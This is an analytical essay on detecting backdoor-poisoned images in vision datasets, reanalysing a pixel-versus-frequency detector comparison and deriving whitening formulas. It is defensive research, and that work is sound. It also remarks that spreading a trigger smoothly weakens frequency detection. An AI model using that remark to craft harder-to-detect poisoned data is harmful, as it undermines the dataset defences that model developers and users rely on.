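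In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) shrank 50,000 objects from ImageNet, a large photo collection, to 40×40 pixels and computed their principal components. The first component, which explains about 24% of the variance, separates dark images from bright ones. The second separates dark objects on bright backgrounds from bright objects on dark backgrounds, and the third depends on whether the top or the bottom is brighter. For handwritten digits, the first component is roughly stroke thickness, according to *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026).

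Face recognition researchers met this problem long before backdoor attacks were a concern. In *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) pointed out that principal components of face photographs preserve differences in lighting, which can make different people hard to tell apart. They cite an earlier finding that lighting and viewing direction almost always change a face image more than a change of person does. With variation that large, a faintly blended pair of glasses has little chance of standing out.

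A rough calculation shows how little variance a small trigger adds compared with the main components of the images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10 contain about 72% of the variance. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for this dataset. The total variance is then 3,072 × 1/16 = 192, and the 16 components average 8.6 each. A trigger that turns one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, so Δ² is 3. At 10% poisoning, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27 to the variance, about a thirtieth of that average. Compressing the images to their ten largest components, as in the traffic-sign test, would probably remove most of such a trigger before clustering.

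However, components with little variance can still carry a lot of information. When Prach and Lampert trained a network on only the first 16 components, it classified 43% of test images correctly. A network trained on all but the first 512 components reached about 85%, although the components it used contain only 2% of the variance. A classifier trained with labels can find weak but useful signals in those components, but k-means doesn't use labels, so nothing makes it favor those signals over brightness.

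This also explains why a trained network's features work better. Training strengthens whatever predicts the label, including the trigger, and does little to preserve other differences between images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested this by merging sevens, eights and nines under one label. Activation clustering still separated the poisoned images with about 99.9% accuracy, instead of splitting the label by digit. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and their method still removed every poisoned car from that label.

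None of these three studies tested frequencies, but doing so would not have helped the raw-pixel methods, because the DCT preserves all distances between images. K-means and principal component analysis would give the same result on unscaled DCT coefficients as on pixels. The raw-pixel methods had no information about which differences between images mattered. For faces, Belhumeur and colleagues got this information from the names of the people, which they used to find directions in which different people differ a lot and photographs of one person differ little. A pixel detector can learn in a similar way from images labelled as clean or poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues trained such a detector in 2021 to compare with their frequency detector.

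## What did the direct comparison of pixels and frequencies find?

A defender who has never seen the trigger has no poisoned images to train a detector on. Zeng and colleagues instead altered copies of clean images in ways that resemble common triggers and trained a network to tell the altered copies from the originals. They then tested the network on real triggers that were absent from its training data. They ran the experiment with frequency coefficients as input and, for comparison, with raw pixels.

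On average, the frequency detectors caught 98.5% of the poisoned images and the pixel detectors caught 46%. On small photographs, the pixel detectors missed most triggers but rarely flagged a clean image, while on faces they flagged about two thirds of all images, clean or poisoned.

### Training on imitation triggers

Zeng and colleagues used five random alterations:

- a white rectangle of random size at a random place
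- a rectangle of random colour and size at a random place
- Gaussian noise, an independent random change to every pixel
- a shadow of random shape
- a second image from the same dataset, multiplied by a small value and laid over the first

Each training set contained equal numbers of clean and altered images. Each test set was half clean and half poisoned with one real trigger.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Detector | Weights in the detector |
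|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 20,000 | Six-layer convolutional network | 292,002 |
| GTSRB | 70,576 | 25,260 | Six-layer convolutional network | 292,002 |
| PubFig | 22,140 | 2,768 | Linear model | 301,058 |

A convolutional network slides small filters, here 3×3, across its input and passes the results to further layers of filters. A 3×3 filter can detect a sharp edge by comparing a pixel with its neighbours, so this design doesn't rule out success on pixels. The linear model is much cruder. It multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a face image by one weight for "clean" and another for "poisoned", adds up the products for each label, and presumably picks the label with the larger total. It has slightly more weights than the convolutional network but no intermediate layers.

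Zeng and colleagues describe the pixel detectors only as the same test without the DCT. This suggests that they used the same images, networks and training settings, but they do not say so explicitly.

### CIFAR-10: few false alarms, most triggers missed

The real triggers were a BadNets-style white square, a watermark and a small patterned square from the earlier Trojan attack, a natural object, a blended Hello Kitty picture, and the two versions of faint noise. The false-positive rates in this table and the ones below are this report's calculations from Zeng and colleagues' figures, using F = 100 + D − 2A, the formula for test sets that are half poisoned. All figures are percentages.

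| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Pixel accuracy | Pixel detection | Pixel false positives | Frequency accuracy | Frequency detection | Frequency false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 49.76 | 1.38 | 1.86 | 94.10 | 90.50 | 2.30 |
| Trojan watermark | 85.17 | 72.19 | 1.85 | 98.85 | 99.99 | 2.29 |
| Trojan square | 55.37 | 12.59 | 1.85 | 98.76 | 99.82 | 2.30 |
| Natural object | 54.19 | 10.24 | 1.86 | 98.66 | 99.61 | 2.29 |
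| Blended picture | 64.52 | 30.90 | 1.86 | 97.00 | 96.30 | 2.30 |
| Faint noise, ℓ2 | 77.31 | 56.46 | 1.84 | 98.85 | 99.99 | 2.29 |
| Faint noise, ℓ0 | 49.08 | 0.00 | 1.84 | 98.86 | 100 | 2.28 |

The recovered rates are nearly the same for every trigger, as expected if each detector was tested on the same 10,000 clean images each time. The formula therefore passes its check on this dataset.

The two detectors discard nearly the same share of clean images, so their detection rates are directly comparable. On average, the frequency detector catches 98.0% of poisoned images and the pixel detector 26.3%. Cleaning a training set with the pixel detector would lose few good images but leave almost three quarters of the poisoned ones in place. The gap in detection rates is the experiment's clearest evidence that the frequency detector separated poisoned images from clean ones better, because a difference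 in threshold can hardly explain it.

The pixel detector did best on triggers that cover much of the picture. It caught 72% of the watermarks, 56% of the ℓ2 noise and 31% of the blends, but no more than 13% of any trigger confined to a few pixels or a small region. The low rates on small triggers are odd because two of the five training alterations were rectangles. The detector caught only about one white square in seventy, even though it had trained on tens of thousands of altered images, many of them with white blocks. The blocks in training had random sizes and may usually have been larger than the trigger.

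Two of the pixel results are worse than chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the poisoned half was presumably the clean half with a trigger added. The pixel detector flagged about 185 of those images when they were clean, 138 when they carried a white square, and none when they carried ℓ0 noise. A detector that merely missed the ℓ0 trigger would still have flagged the original 185, so adding the trigger somehow made the detector less likely to flag them.

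### Traffic signs: figures that do not fit a half-and-half test

| Trigger on GTSRB | Pixel accuracy | Pixel detection | Pixel false positives | Frequency accuracy | Frequency detection | Frequency false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 48.92 | 17.42 | 19.58 | 90.23 | 92.55 | 12.09 |
| Trojan watermark | 57.43 | 31.51 | 16.65 | 93.96 | 100 | 12.08 |
| Trojan square | 48.61 | 16.92 | 19.70 | 93.93 | 99.94 | 12.08 |
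| Natural object | 49.35 | 18.15 | 19.45 | 91.46 | 95.00 | 12.08 |
| Blended picture | 80.63 | 69.91 | 8.65 | 93.67 | 99.43 | 12.09 |
| Faint noise, ℓ2 | 89.53 | 84.65 | 5.59 | 93.96 | 100 | 12.08 |
| Faint noise, ℓ0 | 48.40 | 16.57 | 19.77 | 93.93 | 99.94 | 12.08 |

The frequency detector again caught nearly all the poisoned images, with a mean detection rate of 98.1%, but it also flagged 12% of the clean signs, or about 1,500 of the 12,630 clean test images. That is a high false positive rate for a detector trained on the same kind of sign. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frequencies allow accurate rejection "without sacrificing much of the clean samples", which understates how many clean images the detector rejected here.

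The pixel detector caught 36% of poisoned images on average, and its false-positive rate seems to vary from about 6% to 20% depending on the trigger. The false-positive rate should not vary if the same detector, with the same threshold, was run on the same clean signs each time.

A different mix of images would remove the puzzle. All seven pairs of pixel figures lie on one straight line, to within about 0.01 percentage points:

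A = 0.604 D + 38.39

For a test set with a poisoned fraction p, detection rate D and false-positive rate F, accuracy is A = pD + (1 − p)(100 − F). Matching this to the fitted line gives p = 0.604 and 100 − F = 38.39 / 0.396, or about 97. So if about 60% of the test images were poisoned, instead of half, the pixel detector's false-positive rate was about 3% for every trigger. Two constants fit seven points almost exactly, which makes this explanation much more likely than a false-positive rate that varied. But it contradicts the stated even split, which the frequency figures for the same dataset fit perfectly. The two detectors may have been tested on different sets of images.

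If the pixel detector's false positive rate was 20%, it flagged clean signs slightly more often than signs with a white square, so it was useless against that trigger. If the rate was 3%, it was weak but better than guessing, and it failed by missing triggers, as it did on CIFAR-10. The 3% reading also makes the comparison less fair to the pixel detector, because the frequency detector was then flagging four times as many clean signs. The pixel detector would have caught more than 36% of the poisoned signs if its threshold had been lowered to match that rate. The published figures don't show how many more, because Zeng and colleagues give one point for each detector and no ROC curve.

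### Faces: two thirds of everything flagged

The face test left out the two kinds of faint noise and added a generated facial feature.

| Trigger on PubFig | Pixel accuracy | Pixel detection | Pixel false positives | Frequency accuracy | Frequency detection | Frequency false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 53.05 | 72.27 | 66.17 | 97.74 | 96.94 | 1.46 |
| Trojan watermark | 52.55 | 72.40 | 67.30 | 99.29 | 100 | 1.42 |
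| Trojan square | 57.35 | 82.01 | 67.31 | 99.29 | 100 | 1.42 |
| Natural object | 60.29 | 87.90 | 67.32 | 99.29 | 100 | 1.42 |
| Blended picture | 62.27 | 91.80 | 67.26 | 99.29 | 100 | 1.42 |
| Generated facial feature | 50.27 | 68.30 | 67.76 | 93.96 | 100 | 12.08 |

On faces, the pixel detector caught an average of 79% of the poisoned images, three times its 26% average on CIFAR-10. But it also flagged about 930 of the 1,384 clean faces (67%), while the frequency detector flagged about 20 of them. Flagging faces at random at the same rate would have caught 67% of the poisoned ones, so the pixel detector beat guessing by 12 percentage points, compared with 24 on CIFAR-10. By this measure, it did worse on faces despite its higher detection rate. Against the generated facial feature, it beat guessing by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero in a test of this size.

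The pixel detector caught 79% of poisoned images while flagging 67% of clean faces. Raising its threshold until it flagged only 1.4% of clean faces could not have increased its detection rate, so it would have caught at most 79%. The frequency detector caught 99.5%.

Zeng and colleagues noted that the pixel detection rate rose on PubFig while average accuracy fell. They inferred that the false-positive rate must have gone up, but did not quantify it. The accuracies in their table average 62% on CIFAR-10, 60% on GTSRB and 56% on PubFig. Their inference is right for the face images in PubFig, but it does not apply to pixel detectors in general. On CIFAR-10, the pixel detector raised slightly fewer false alarms than the frequency detector.

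The frequency detector flagged about 20 clean faces in each of the other five tests, but the formula gives 167 for the last row, the test with the generated feature. The clean faces were probably the same ones, because the pixel figure in that row is close to the other pixel figures. The pair 93.96 and 100 also appears twice in the frequency results for traffic signs, which suggests that someone copied it into the wrong place. With the usual 1.4% of false positives, a detection rate of 100% would have given an accuracy of 99.29%, as in the rows above.

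The supplement seems to contain a similar error, where the watermark results for a five-layer network are identical to those for a four-layer one and do not fit the rest of their row. If the face pair is a copying error, the true detection rate for generated features is unknown. That gap would matter because this is the only trigger in the experiment that does not resemble any of the five training alterations.

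The 98.50% detection rate in the abstract is the plain average of the frequency detection rates over all 20 pairs of dataset and trigger. The same average for pixels is 45.7%. One doubtful row can't change the frequency average much, as it would still be 93.5% if the detector had missed every generated feature. The average doesn't include clean images, so the 12% loss on traffic signs does not affect it.

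### A network picked by its test scores

The supplement describes how Zeng and colleagues chose a six-layer detector. They trained eight detectors of increasing size on CIFAR-10 frequencies and tested each on six of the triggers, leaving out the blend. They wanted the simplest network that did well on all six, and counted anything above 90% as satisfactory.

| Detector on CIFAR-10 frequencies | Weights | Training accuracy | White squares caught | ℓ0 noise caught | False positives (calculated) |
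|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6,146 | 83.35 | 28.41 | 50.00 | 20.7 |
| One hidden layer of 128 units | 393,602 | 88.23 | 21.89 | 23.50 | 12.3 |
| 3 convolutional layers, up to 32 filters | 10,214 | 95.55 | 72.85 | 47.03 | 5.6 |
| 3 layers, up to 64 filters | 31,862 | 97.15 | 71.72 | 14.61 | 3.2 |
| 3 layers, up to 128 filters | 109,718 | 98.36 | 75.44 | 97.80 | 2.9 |
| 4 layers, up to 128 filters | 245,014 | 98.44 | 78.18 | 93.43 | 2.9 |
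| 5 layers, up to 128 filters | 278,870 | 98.58 | 77.33 | 82.56 | 2.8 |
| 6 layers, up to 128 filters | 292,002 | 98.64 | 90.50 | 100 | 2.3 |

Every detector, including the linear model, caught more than 99% of the images with the other four triggers, but the linear model also flagged a fifth of the clean images. Converting the small photographs to frequencies was therefore not enough to make it easy to tell poisoned ones from clean ones. The larger networks mainly added a lower false-positive rate and the ability to find small white squares.

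The last row is also the CIFAR-10 result in the main table, so Zeng and colleagues chose their network by its scores on the same triggers they reported. A search that stops at the first network to score above 90% on every trigger will always produce reported scores above 90%. The white squares passed that threshold by half a percentage point. Researchers normally guard against this by choosing the network on one set of triggers and reporting results on another. Training accuracy could not have guided the choice, because it hardly differs among the four largest convolutional networks.

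Choosing the network on the test triggers made the frequency detector look a little better than it should, but did not create the gap between it and the pixel detector. Across the six triggers, the chosen network has a mean detection rate of 98.3%. The other three networks with up to 128 filters have means of 95.4%, 95.2% and 93.2%, about three to five points lower, while the pixel detector's mean is 25.5%. The GTSRB results also support this conclusion, because the same network, picked for its performance on CIFAR-10, detected triggers just as well on traffic signs.

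### No matching search for pixels

The more serious weakness is that the pixel detector apparently used whichever network had worked best on frequencies. The supplement reports tests of eight networks on frequencies but no such search for pixels.

In the ablation by Zeng and colleagues, detection of ℓ0 noise rose from 15% to 98% when the three-layer network got twice as many filters, fell to 83% with two more layers, and rose to 100% with another layer, which increased the number of weights by only 5%. These jumps look more like luck in training than a steady benefit from size. If pixel detectors are equally erratic, one pixel network that catches 0% of the ℓ0 noise is weak evidence about what pixel networks can do. Zeng and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and the large test sets do not make up for this, since 10,000 images with the same trigger still test only one trained network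 against one pattern.

They also leave out the training accuracy of the pixel detectors, which would be the most useful missing number because it would distinguish between two faults that need different remedies. Low accuracy would mean that the network never learned to recognise the imitations, while high accuracy would mean that it learned to recognise them well but that this did not carry over to real triggers.

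The training settings may also have put pixels at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, at a learning rate of 0.05 for the convolutional network and 0.01 for the linear model, compared with the usual default of 0.001. In Adam's first steps, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate. Suppose the face pixels are scaled from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5. If all 150,528 of the linear model's weights for one output move in the same direction, which is possible because no pixel value is negative, the output shifts by about 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.5, or roughly 750, on a typical face. A shift that large would push nearly every face toward the same classification, whether or not it carried a trigger. DCT coefficients have mixed signs and are mostly close to zero in a photograph, so without rescaling the same steps would add up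 to much less. This calculation is rough, and later steps can correct a bad early one. Still, flagging 67% of clean faces and 79% of poisoned ones is much like what a detector would do if its output had drifted to one side.

For faces, Zeng and colleagues considered only a linear model, because it did so well on frequencies that they saw no need for another network. That choice is reasonable for building a frequency detector, but it is a poor test of how well a detector can work from pixels, because a linear model gives each pixel position a fixed weight and cannot recognize the same edge in different positions.

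### How much the detector knew in advance

Zeng and colleagues describe their detector as working without prior knowledge of the attack. It was not trained on the exact triggers, and they note in the supplement that the random alterations used in training differ from the triggers in shape and values. But the researchers chose those alterations because they follow the same general methods as known attacks, so the detector was tested on new examples of the types of trigger it was trained on. White rectangles resemble the white square, coloured ones resemble the Trojan square and the pasted object, random noise resembles the ℓ2 noise, and the random blend is made in almost the same way as the blended trigger.

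This probably raises the detection rates above what a defender would get against an unfamiliar kind of trigger, and Zeng and colleagues built a smooth trigger on which the detector did much worse. But it does not explain the gap between pixels and frequencies, since both detectors apparently trained on the same alterations, and if anything it makes the pixel result more surprising.

### Larger images are easier, at least in frequencies

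The linear model detected 28% of the white squares on CIFAR-10 and 97% on PubFig. The datasets differ in content as well as image size, so Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of size separately. They rescaled the PubFig faces to ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels and trained a linear frequency detector at each width. The detectors separated clean from poisoned images better as width increased, and Zeng and colleagues judged the results satisfactory above 160 pixels.

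They explain this by the number of coefficients. The DCT of a larger image has more high-frequency entries, so a trigger can leave traces in more of them. The shape of the spectrum may also contribute. Under a 1/f² law, the power at the highest frequency along one side is about a fifty-thousandth of the power at frequency 1 in an image 224 pixels wide, compared with a thousandth in an image 32 pixels wide. A sharp-edged trigger in the larger image therefore has much less background power to stand out against. The linear model also gains weights as the image grows, from 6,146 to 301,058, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the other two.

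There is no equivalent test for pixels. The pixel detector for PubFig's large face images beat guessing by less than the one for CIFAR-10, but it was also a linear model instead of a convolutional network. Image size, image content and type of detector all differed between the two datasets, so any of them could explain why the detector for CIFAR-10 missed triggers while the one for PubFig raised mass false alarms.

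### Later tests of the frequency detector

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) used the frequency detector as a baseline for their own method in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, testing it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, it caught every image with a BadNets or Trojan trigger and 90.7% of those with a blended trigger, while flagging only 0.8% of clean images. This matched or beat the original result. On GTSRB, it caught similar shares of poisoned images but flagged 34% of clean ones, nearly three times the 12% implied by the 2021 figures.

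Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, got worse results on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 89% of the BadNets images and 83% of the blended ones, and flagged about 19% of the clean images in both cases. False-positive rates for nominally the same method on the same photographs thus range from under 1% to about 19%. Detection rates for sharp-edged triggers have stayed fairly high across tests, but the low false-positive rate depends heavily on who trained the detector and how.

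*VDC* and the study by Qi and colleagues compare the frequency detector with methods that use a trained model or the image's label, but neither includes the pixel detector. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) also leaves the pixel detector out of its list of defences, and it trains the frequency detector using only the clean examples available to the defence it proposes. The pixel half of the comparison would be hard to rerun exactly, because the code page that Zeng and colleagues published describes programs for the frequency detector and their smooth trigger but mentions none for the pixel detector.

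## Why would a reversible transform make poisoned images easier to separate?

The DCT is reversible, so the coefficients contain the same information about a trigger as the pixels, and a detector with unlimited data and computing power would do equally well with either. Yet in the 2021 comparison the frequency detectors caught more than twice as many poisoned images as the pixel detectors. The difference must come from how the detectors used their inputs. Possible causes are the relative size of the inputs, a non-linear step before the detector, the training method and the amount of training data.

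### One linear classifier, written two ways

A linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its inputs. Write x for the list of pixel values, Q for the DCT as a matrix, and c = Qx for the coefficients. A classifier with weights v on the coefficients gives an image the score

v · c = v · Qx = (Qᵀv) · x

The last expression is a linear classifier on the pixels. Its weights, Qᵀv, are the inverse DCT of v, and it gives every image the same score as the original classifier on the coefficients. In the eight-pixel row, for example, a classifier that uses only coefficient 7 is the same as one that weights the pixels by 0.10, −0.28, 0.42, −0.49, 0.49, −0.42, 0.28 and −0.10. Every linear classifier on coefficients therefore has an equivalent on pixels with the same detection and false-positive rates.

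Rescaling the coefficients does not break this equivalence. If we divide a coefficient by 50, a linear classifier can multiply that coefficient's weight by 50 and give the same scores. Taking logarithms breaks it, because no weighted sum of pixels equals a weighted sum of logarithms of coefficients. Without a logarithm or some other non-linear step, a linear detector can gain from the DCT only if training finds better weights for the coefficients than for the pixels.

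An experiment by Frank and colleagues shows that much can depend on the steps that accompany the transform. They trained several classifiers to decide whether a 128×128 picture was a real photograph or, if not, which of four GANs had made it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours, gives each image the most common label among the training images closest to it. It was right for 40.0% of bedroom pictures and 29.2% of faces when it used pixels, and for 81.6% and 71.6% when it used DCT coefficients.

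The whole gain of about 42 percentage points must come from what Frank and colleagues did after the transform. They took the logarithm of the coefficients and then standardised each one, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The transform itself cannot have contributed, because it leaves every image with the same nearest neighbours. For the pixel comparison, they only scaled the values to run from −1 to 1, which also leaves the neighbours unchanged. They did not test the logarithm and the standardising separately.

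### A known faint signal in Gaussian variation

Standardising can help a great deal even without a logarithm, and a simple model explains why. Suppose that clean images vary around their average in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) way, and that a trigger adds the same fixed pattern s to every image. A watermark comes close to this, although a patch that overwrites pixels does not quite fit. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of inputs varies together among clean images. A detector with weights w then separates the two groups by

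d = (w · s) / √(wᵀΣw)

This separation, d, is the distance between the average scores of poisoned and clean images, measured in standard deviations of the score. At d = 0, the detector does no better than chance. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Medical physicists use the same model to work out how well a faint lesion shows up in a CT scan. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the best possible weights as Σ⁻¹s, the signal multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the frequencies vary independently, this reduces to one division per frequency. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* accordingly sets each weight to the signal at that frequency divided by the noise power there. With s(k) for the trigger's strength at frequency k and σ²(k) for the clean variance, the best separation satisfies

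d² = Σ s(k)² / σ²(k)

where the sum runs over all frequencies. This is whitening: we divide every coefficient by its standard deviation among clean images, so that all of them vary equally, and then look for the rescaled trigger. A frequency at which photographs hardly vary can contribute a lot to the sum even if the trigger is weak there.

The simpler choice is to use the trigger itself as the weights. Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, give the separation for this detector, which in the same notation is

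d = Σ s(k)² / √(Σ s(k)² σ²(k))

The clean variances are now added together in the denominator. If the trigger has any strength at a frequency where photographs vary enormously, that frequency's term can dominate the sum.

According to *Optimization of Low‐Contrast Detectability in Abdominal Imaging*, this cruder detector predicts human performance on CT images well, because people show little sign of being able to whiten noise. If the same is true of photographs, it may partly explain why a machine can find a trigger that people overlook.

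Poludniowski and colleagues also calculated the detector's separation once from pixels and once from frequencies, using repeated scans of a test object. The two results agreed closely when the scanner built its images in a nearly linear way. When the reconstruction was strongly non-linear, the frequency calculation gave higher values because it assumes that the noise has the same statistics everywhere in the image. The frequency calculation is therefore convenient when that assumption holds but can mislead otherwise.

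### Two coefficients worked through

Suppose each image has only two coefficients. Among clean images, their variances are 10,000 and 4, so their standard deviations are 100 and 2. The trigger adds 6 to both coefficients.

Without whitening, both weights are 6. The trigger raises the score by 6 × 6 + 6 × 6 = 72. The variance of the clean score is 36 × 10,000 + 36 × 4 = 360,144, so the standard deviation is about 600. The separation is 72/600 = 0.12.

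With whitening, d² = 36/10,000 + 36/4 = 9.0036, so the separation is 3.0. Nearly all of it comes from the second coefficient, where the trigger moves the image by three standard deviations.

Now set each detector's threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, where it flags 2.3% of clean images:

| Detector | Weights | Separation | AUC | Detection rate at 2.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
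| Raw trigger | 6 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 3% |
| Whitened | 0.0006 and 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 84% |

Lowering the raw detector's threshold far enough would also raise its detection rate to 84%, but it would then flag 81% of clean images. The same weak separation can therefore cause either missed triggers or many false alarms, depending on the threshold. The pixel detectors in 2021 had these two failures, one on small photographs and the other on faces.

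We can convert the example back to pixels. In an image of two pixels, the first coefficient is their sum divided by √2 and the second is their difference divided by √2. A trigger that adds 6 to both coefficients brightens one pixel by 8.5 and leaves the other unchanged. Among clean images, each pixel has a standard deviation of 71, and the two are almost always nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.999.

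The raw detector uses only the altered pixel, where a rise of 8.5 is negligible next to a normal variation of 71. The whitened detector subtracts one pixel from the other, with weights of about +1.061 and −1.060. The difference between the pixels has a standard deviation of only 2.8 in clean images, so a change of 8.5 stands out.

The whitened detector is an ordinary linear classifier on pixels, as the equivalence implies, but its two weights have to cancel almost exactly. The separation falls from 3.0 to 1.9 if the second weight is 5% too small, and to 0.6 if it is 20% too small. When the classifier uses the transform's coefficients instead, a 20% error in the large weight is harmless because the strong and weak variation are separate inputs.

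### Why the DCT reduces whitening to rescaling

In general, whitening requires the covariance between every pair of inputs. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. A 224×224 colour image of a face has 150,528 inputs, which gives about 11.3 billion entries. If the DCT coefficients are uncorrelated, whitening requires only the variance of each coefficient.

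For a simple model of an image row, the coefficients are exactly uncorrelated. Suppose that each pixel equals the one to its left plus an independent Gaussian step with variance τ². The probability of a row then depends only on the sum of squared differences between neighbours. By Strang's result, that sum equals the sum of the squared DCT coefficients, each multiplied by 2 − 2cos(πk/N). The probability therefore splits into one factor for each coefficient. The coefficients are independent, and coefficient k has the variance

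σ²(k) = τ² / (2 − 2cos(πk/N))

At low frequencies this variance is close to τ²N²/(π²k²), which is the 1/f² law of natural photographs. In a row of 32 pixels, coefficient 1 has about 410 times the variance of coefficient 31. Coefficient 0, the average brightness, can take any value in this model, so it contributes nothing to the whitened separation. A similar two-dimensional model, with differences both across and down, leads to the same law.

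The model also gives a simple formula for how detectable a trigger is after whitening. The squared separation is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the trigger alone, divided by τ². As an illustration, let brightness run from 0 to 1, let neighbours typically differ by τ = 0.05, and let each trigger reach a height of 0.2:

| Trigger in a row of pixels | Energy | Separation after whitening |
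|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel in the middle | 0.04 | 5.7 |
| One bright pixel at the end | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| A bar eight pixels wide in the middle | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| A bump that rises over eight steps and falls over eight | 0.22 | 2.0 |

The bar has eight times the energy of the single pixel but is no easier to detect, because both have two edges. A pixel at the end of the row is harder to detect because it has only one edge inside the image. The bump has five times the single pixel's energy but about a third of its separation. So whitening helps mainly against sharp triggers, and an attacker who knows this can spread the change out.

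Photographs are more complicated than this model. Their coefficients are nearly uncorrelated but not independent, since a picture with one sharp edge tends to have many large high-frequency coefficients at once. The three colours of a pixel are also strongly correlated, and applying the DCT to each colour separately doesn't remove that correlation. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation therefore only approximately whitens the image, though it removes most of the large imbalance between low and high frequencies.

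The approximation helps most when data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues had only about 11,000 clean faces for training. That is plenty for estimating one variance per DCT coefficient, but it cannot determine a covariance matrix for 150,528 inputs, because the images vary in fewer than 11,000 independent directions. This advantage of the DCT is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where 50,000 clean images with 3,072 inputs each are enough to whiten the pixels directly.

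### What a logarithm adds

A linear detector responds to a trigger's average effect on each coefficient, so even with standardised coefficients it misses triggers that have no average effect. Random noise, for example, raises a coefficient as often as it lowers it.

Taking the logarithm of a coefficient's magnitude solves this problem because it ignores the sign, so large positive and large negative values both give high results. If noise doubles the variance of a coefficient, the coefficient's average stays the same, but the average of its log magnitude rises by ½ ln 2, or 0.35. In the Gaussian model the log magnitude has a standard deviation of 1.11, so the separation from one coefficient is 0.31 standard deviations. That is weak evidence, but a linear detector can combine many coefficients. With 100 such coefficients varying independently, the separation is 3.1 standard deviations.

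The logarithm also does much of the rescaling. After it is applied, any Gaussian coefficient with an average of zero has a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11, whatever its original variance. The two coefficients in the worked example, with standard deviations of 100 and 2, would both end up with a standard deviation of 1.11.

Discarding the sign lowers the detection rate when the sign is predictable. In the worked example, a detector that uses only the second coefficient and flags values above 4 catches 84% of poisoned images at 2.3% false positives. A detector that uses the magnitude flags values in both tails of the distribution, so it needs a threshold of 4.56 to keep the same false positive rate, and it catches 76%. If the trigger adds 6 in half of the images and subtracts 6 in the other half, the magnitude detector still catches 76%, but the first detector catches only 42%.

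Signs change like this whenever a patch moves. In the eight-pixel row, coefficient 7 is −0.49 when the fourth pixel is bright and +0.49 when the fifth is bright instead. This move reverses the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient without changing the even-numbered ones, so all the magnitudes stay the same. The full set of DCT coefficients gives the patch's exact position, but these two positions can't be distinguished without the signs.

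Losing the trigger's position mostly helps a defender who does not know where the trigger will be. DCT magnitudes still keep some information about position, however. A bright pixel at the end of the row has 25% of its energy in the four highest-frequency coefficients, compared with 57% for the fourth pixel. Fourier magnitudes stay exactly the same when a pattern shifts, provided that any part that leaves one side of the image re-enters on the other.

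### How training treats weak inputs

Training may not find the best weights, even when they exist in both pixels and coefficients. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The DCT turns this direction in the same way as it turns the images, so a linear detector on pixels and one on unscaled coefficients give the same outputs after every step if both start with all weights at zero. Both learn slowly from weak variation. In the worked example with a squared-error objective, the variance of 10,000 limits how large a step can safely be, so the weight on the second coefficient takes about 2,500 times as many steps to settle as the weight on the first.

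A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Ridge regression adds such a penalty to a linear model, which acts like adding the same extra variance in every direction. An extra variance of 1,000 barely changes the first coefficient's variance of 10,000 but is far larger than the second's variance of 4, so the separation falls from 3.0 to 0.7. The effect is again the same for pixels and unscaled coefficients, and standardising the coefficients before training largely avoids it.

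Frank and colleagues trained penalised linear models to distinguish real faces from those generated by StyleGAN. Accuracy was 75.8% with pixels and 100% with frequency coefficients. On bedroom pictures from the version of StyleGAN with the heaviest smoothing, accuracy was 52.6% with pixels and 84.2% with coefficients. They had taken logarithms of the coefficients and standardised them, so the gain may come from logarithms letting a linear model express more rules, from easier training, or from both.

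Adam, the optimizer Zeng and colleagues used, does depend on the coordinates. It divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Early in training, most of that gradient is random variation between small batches of images, and the size of this variation is proportional to σ(k), the standard deviation of the input. The trigger's consistent contribution to the step is therefore roughly s(k)/σ(k).

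Under that rough assumption, Adam moves the two weights in the worked example in the proportion 6/100 to 6/2, or 0.06 to 3. The resulting detector has a separation of 2.2 and catches a little over half of the poisoned images at 2.3% false positives. On pixels, the separation stays at 0.12, because both pixels have a standard deviation of 71 and Adam divides both steps by the same number. In effect, Adam partly whitens the coefficients. This could produce a gap between pixels and frequencies even without a logarithm or explicit rescaling, although the calculation covers only the early steps of training a linear detector.

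### Fine detail in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks reuse each filter's weights at every position, so a single weight multiplies both strong and weak inputs. The argument about Adam therefore does not directly apply to them.

On pixels, a 3×3 filter can do much of the whitening by subtracting a pixel's neighbours from the pixel, which removes most of the slow variation and keeps edges. In the random-step model, this subtraction is exactly the multiplication by Σ⁻¹ that gives the best weights. But the filter's weights must sum to nearly zero, and they have to be learned while strong low frequencies pass through every window of the filter. The network must then distinguish the trigger's edges from those of the picture.

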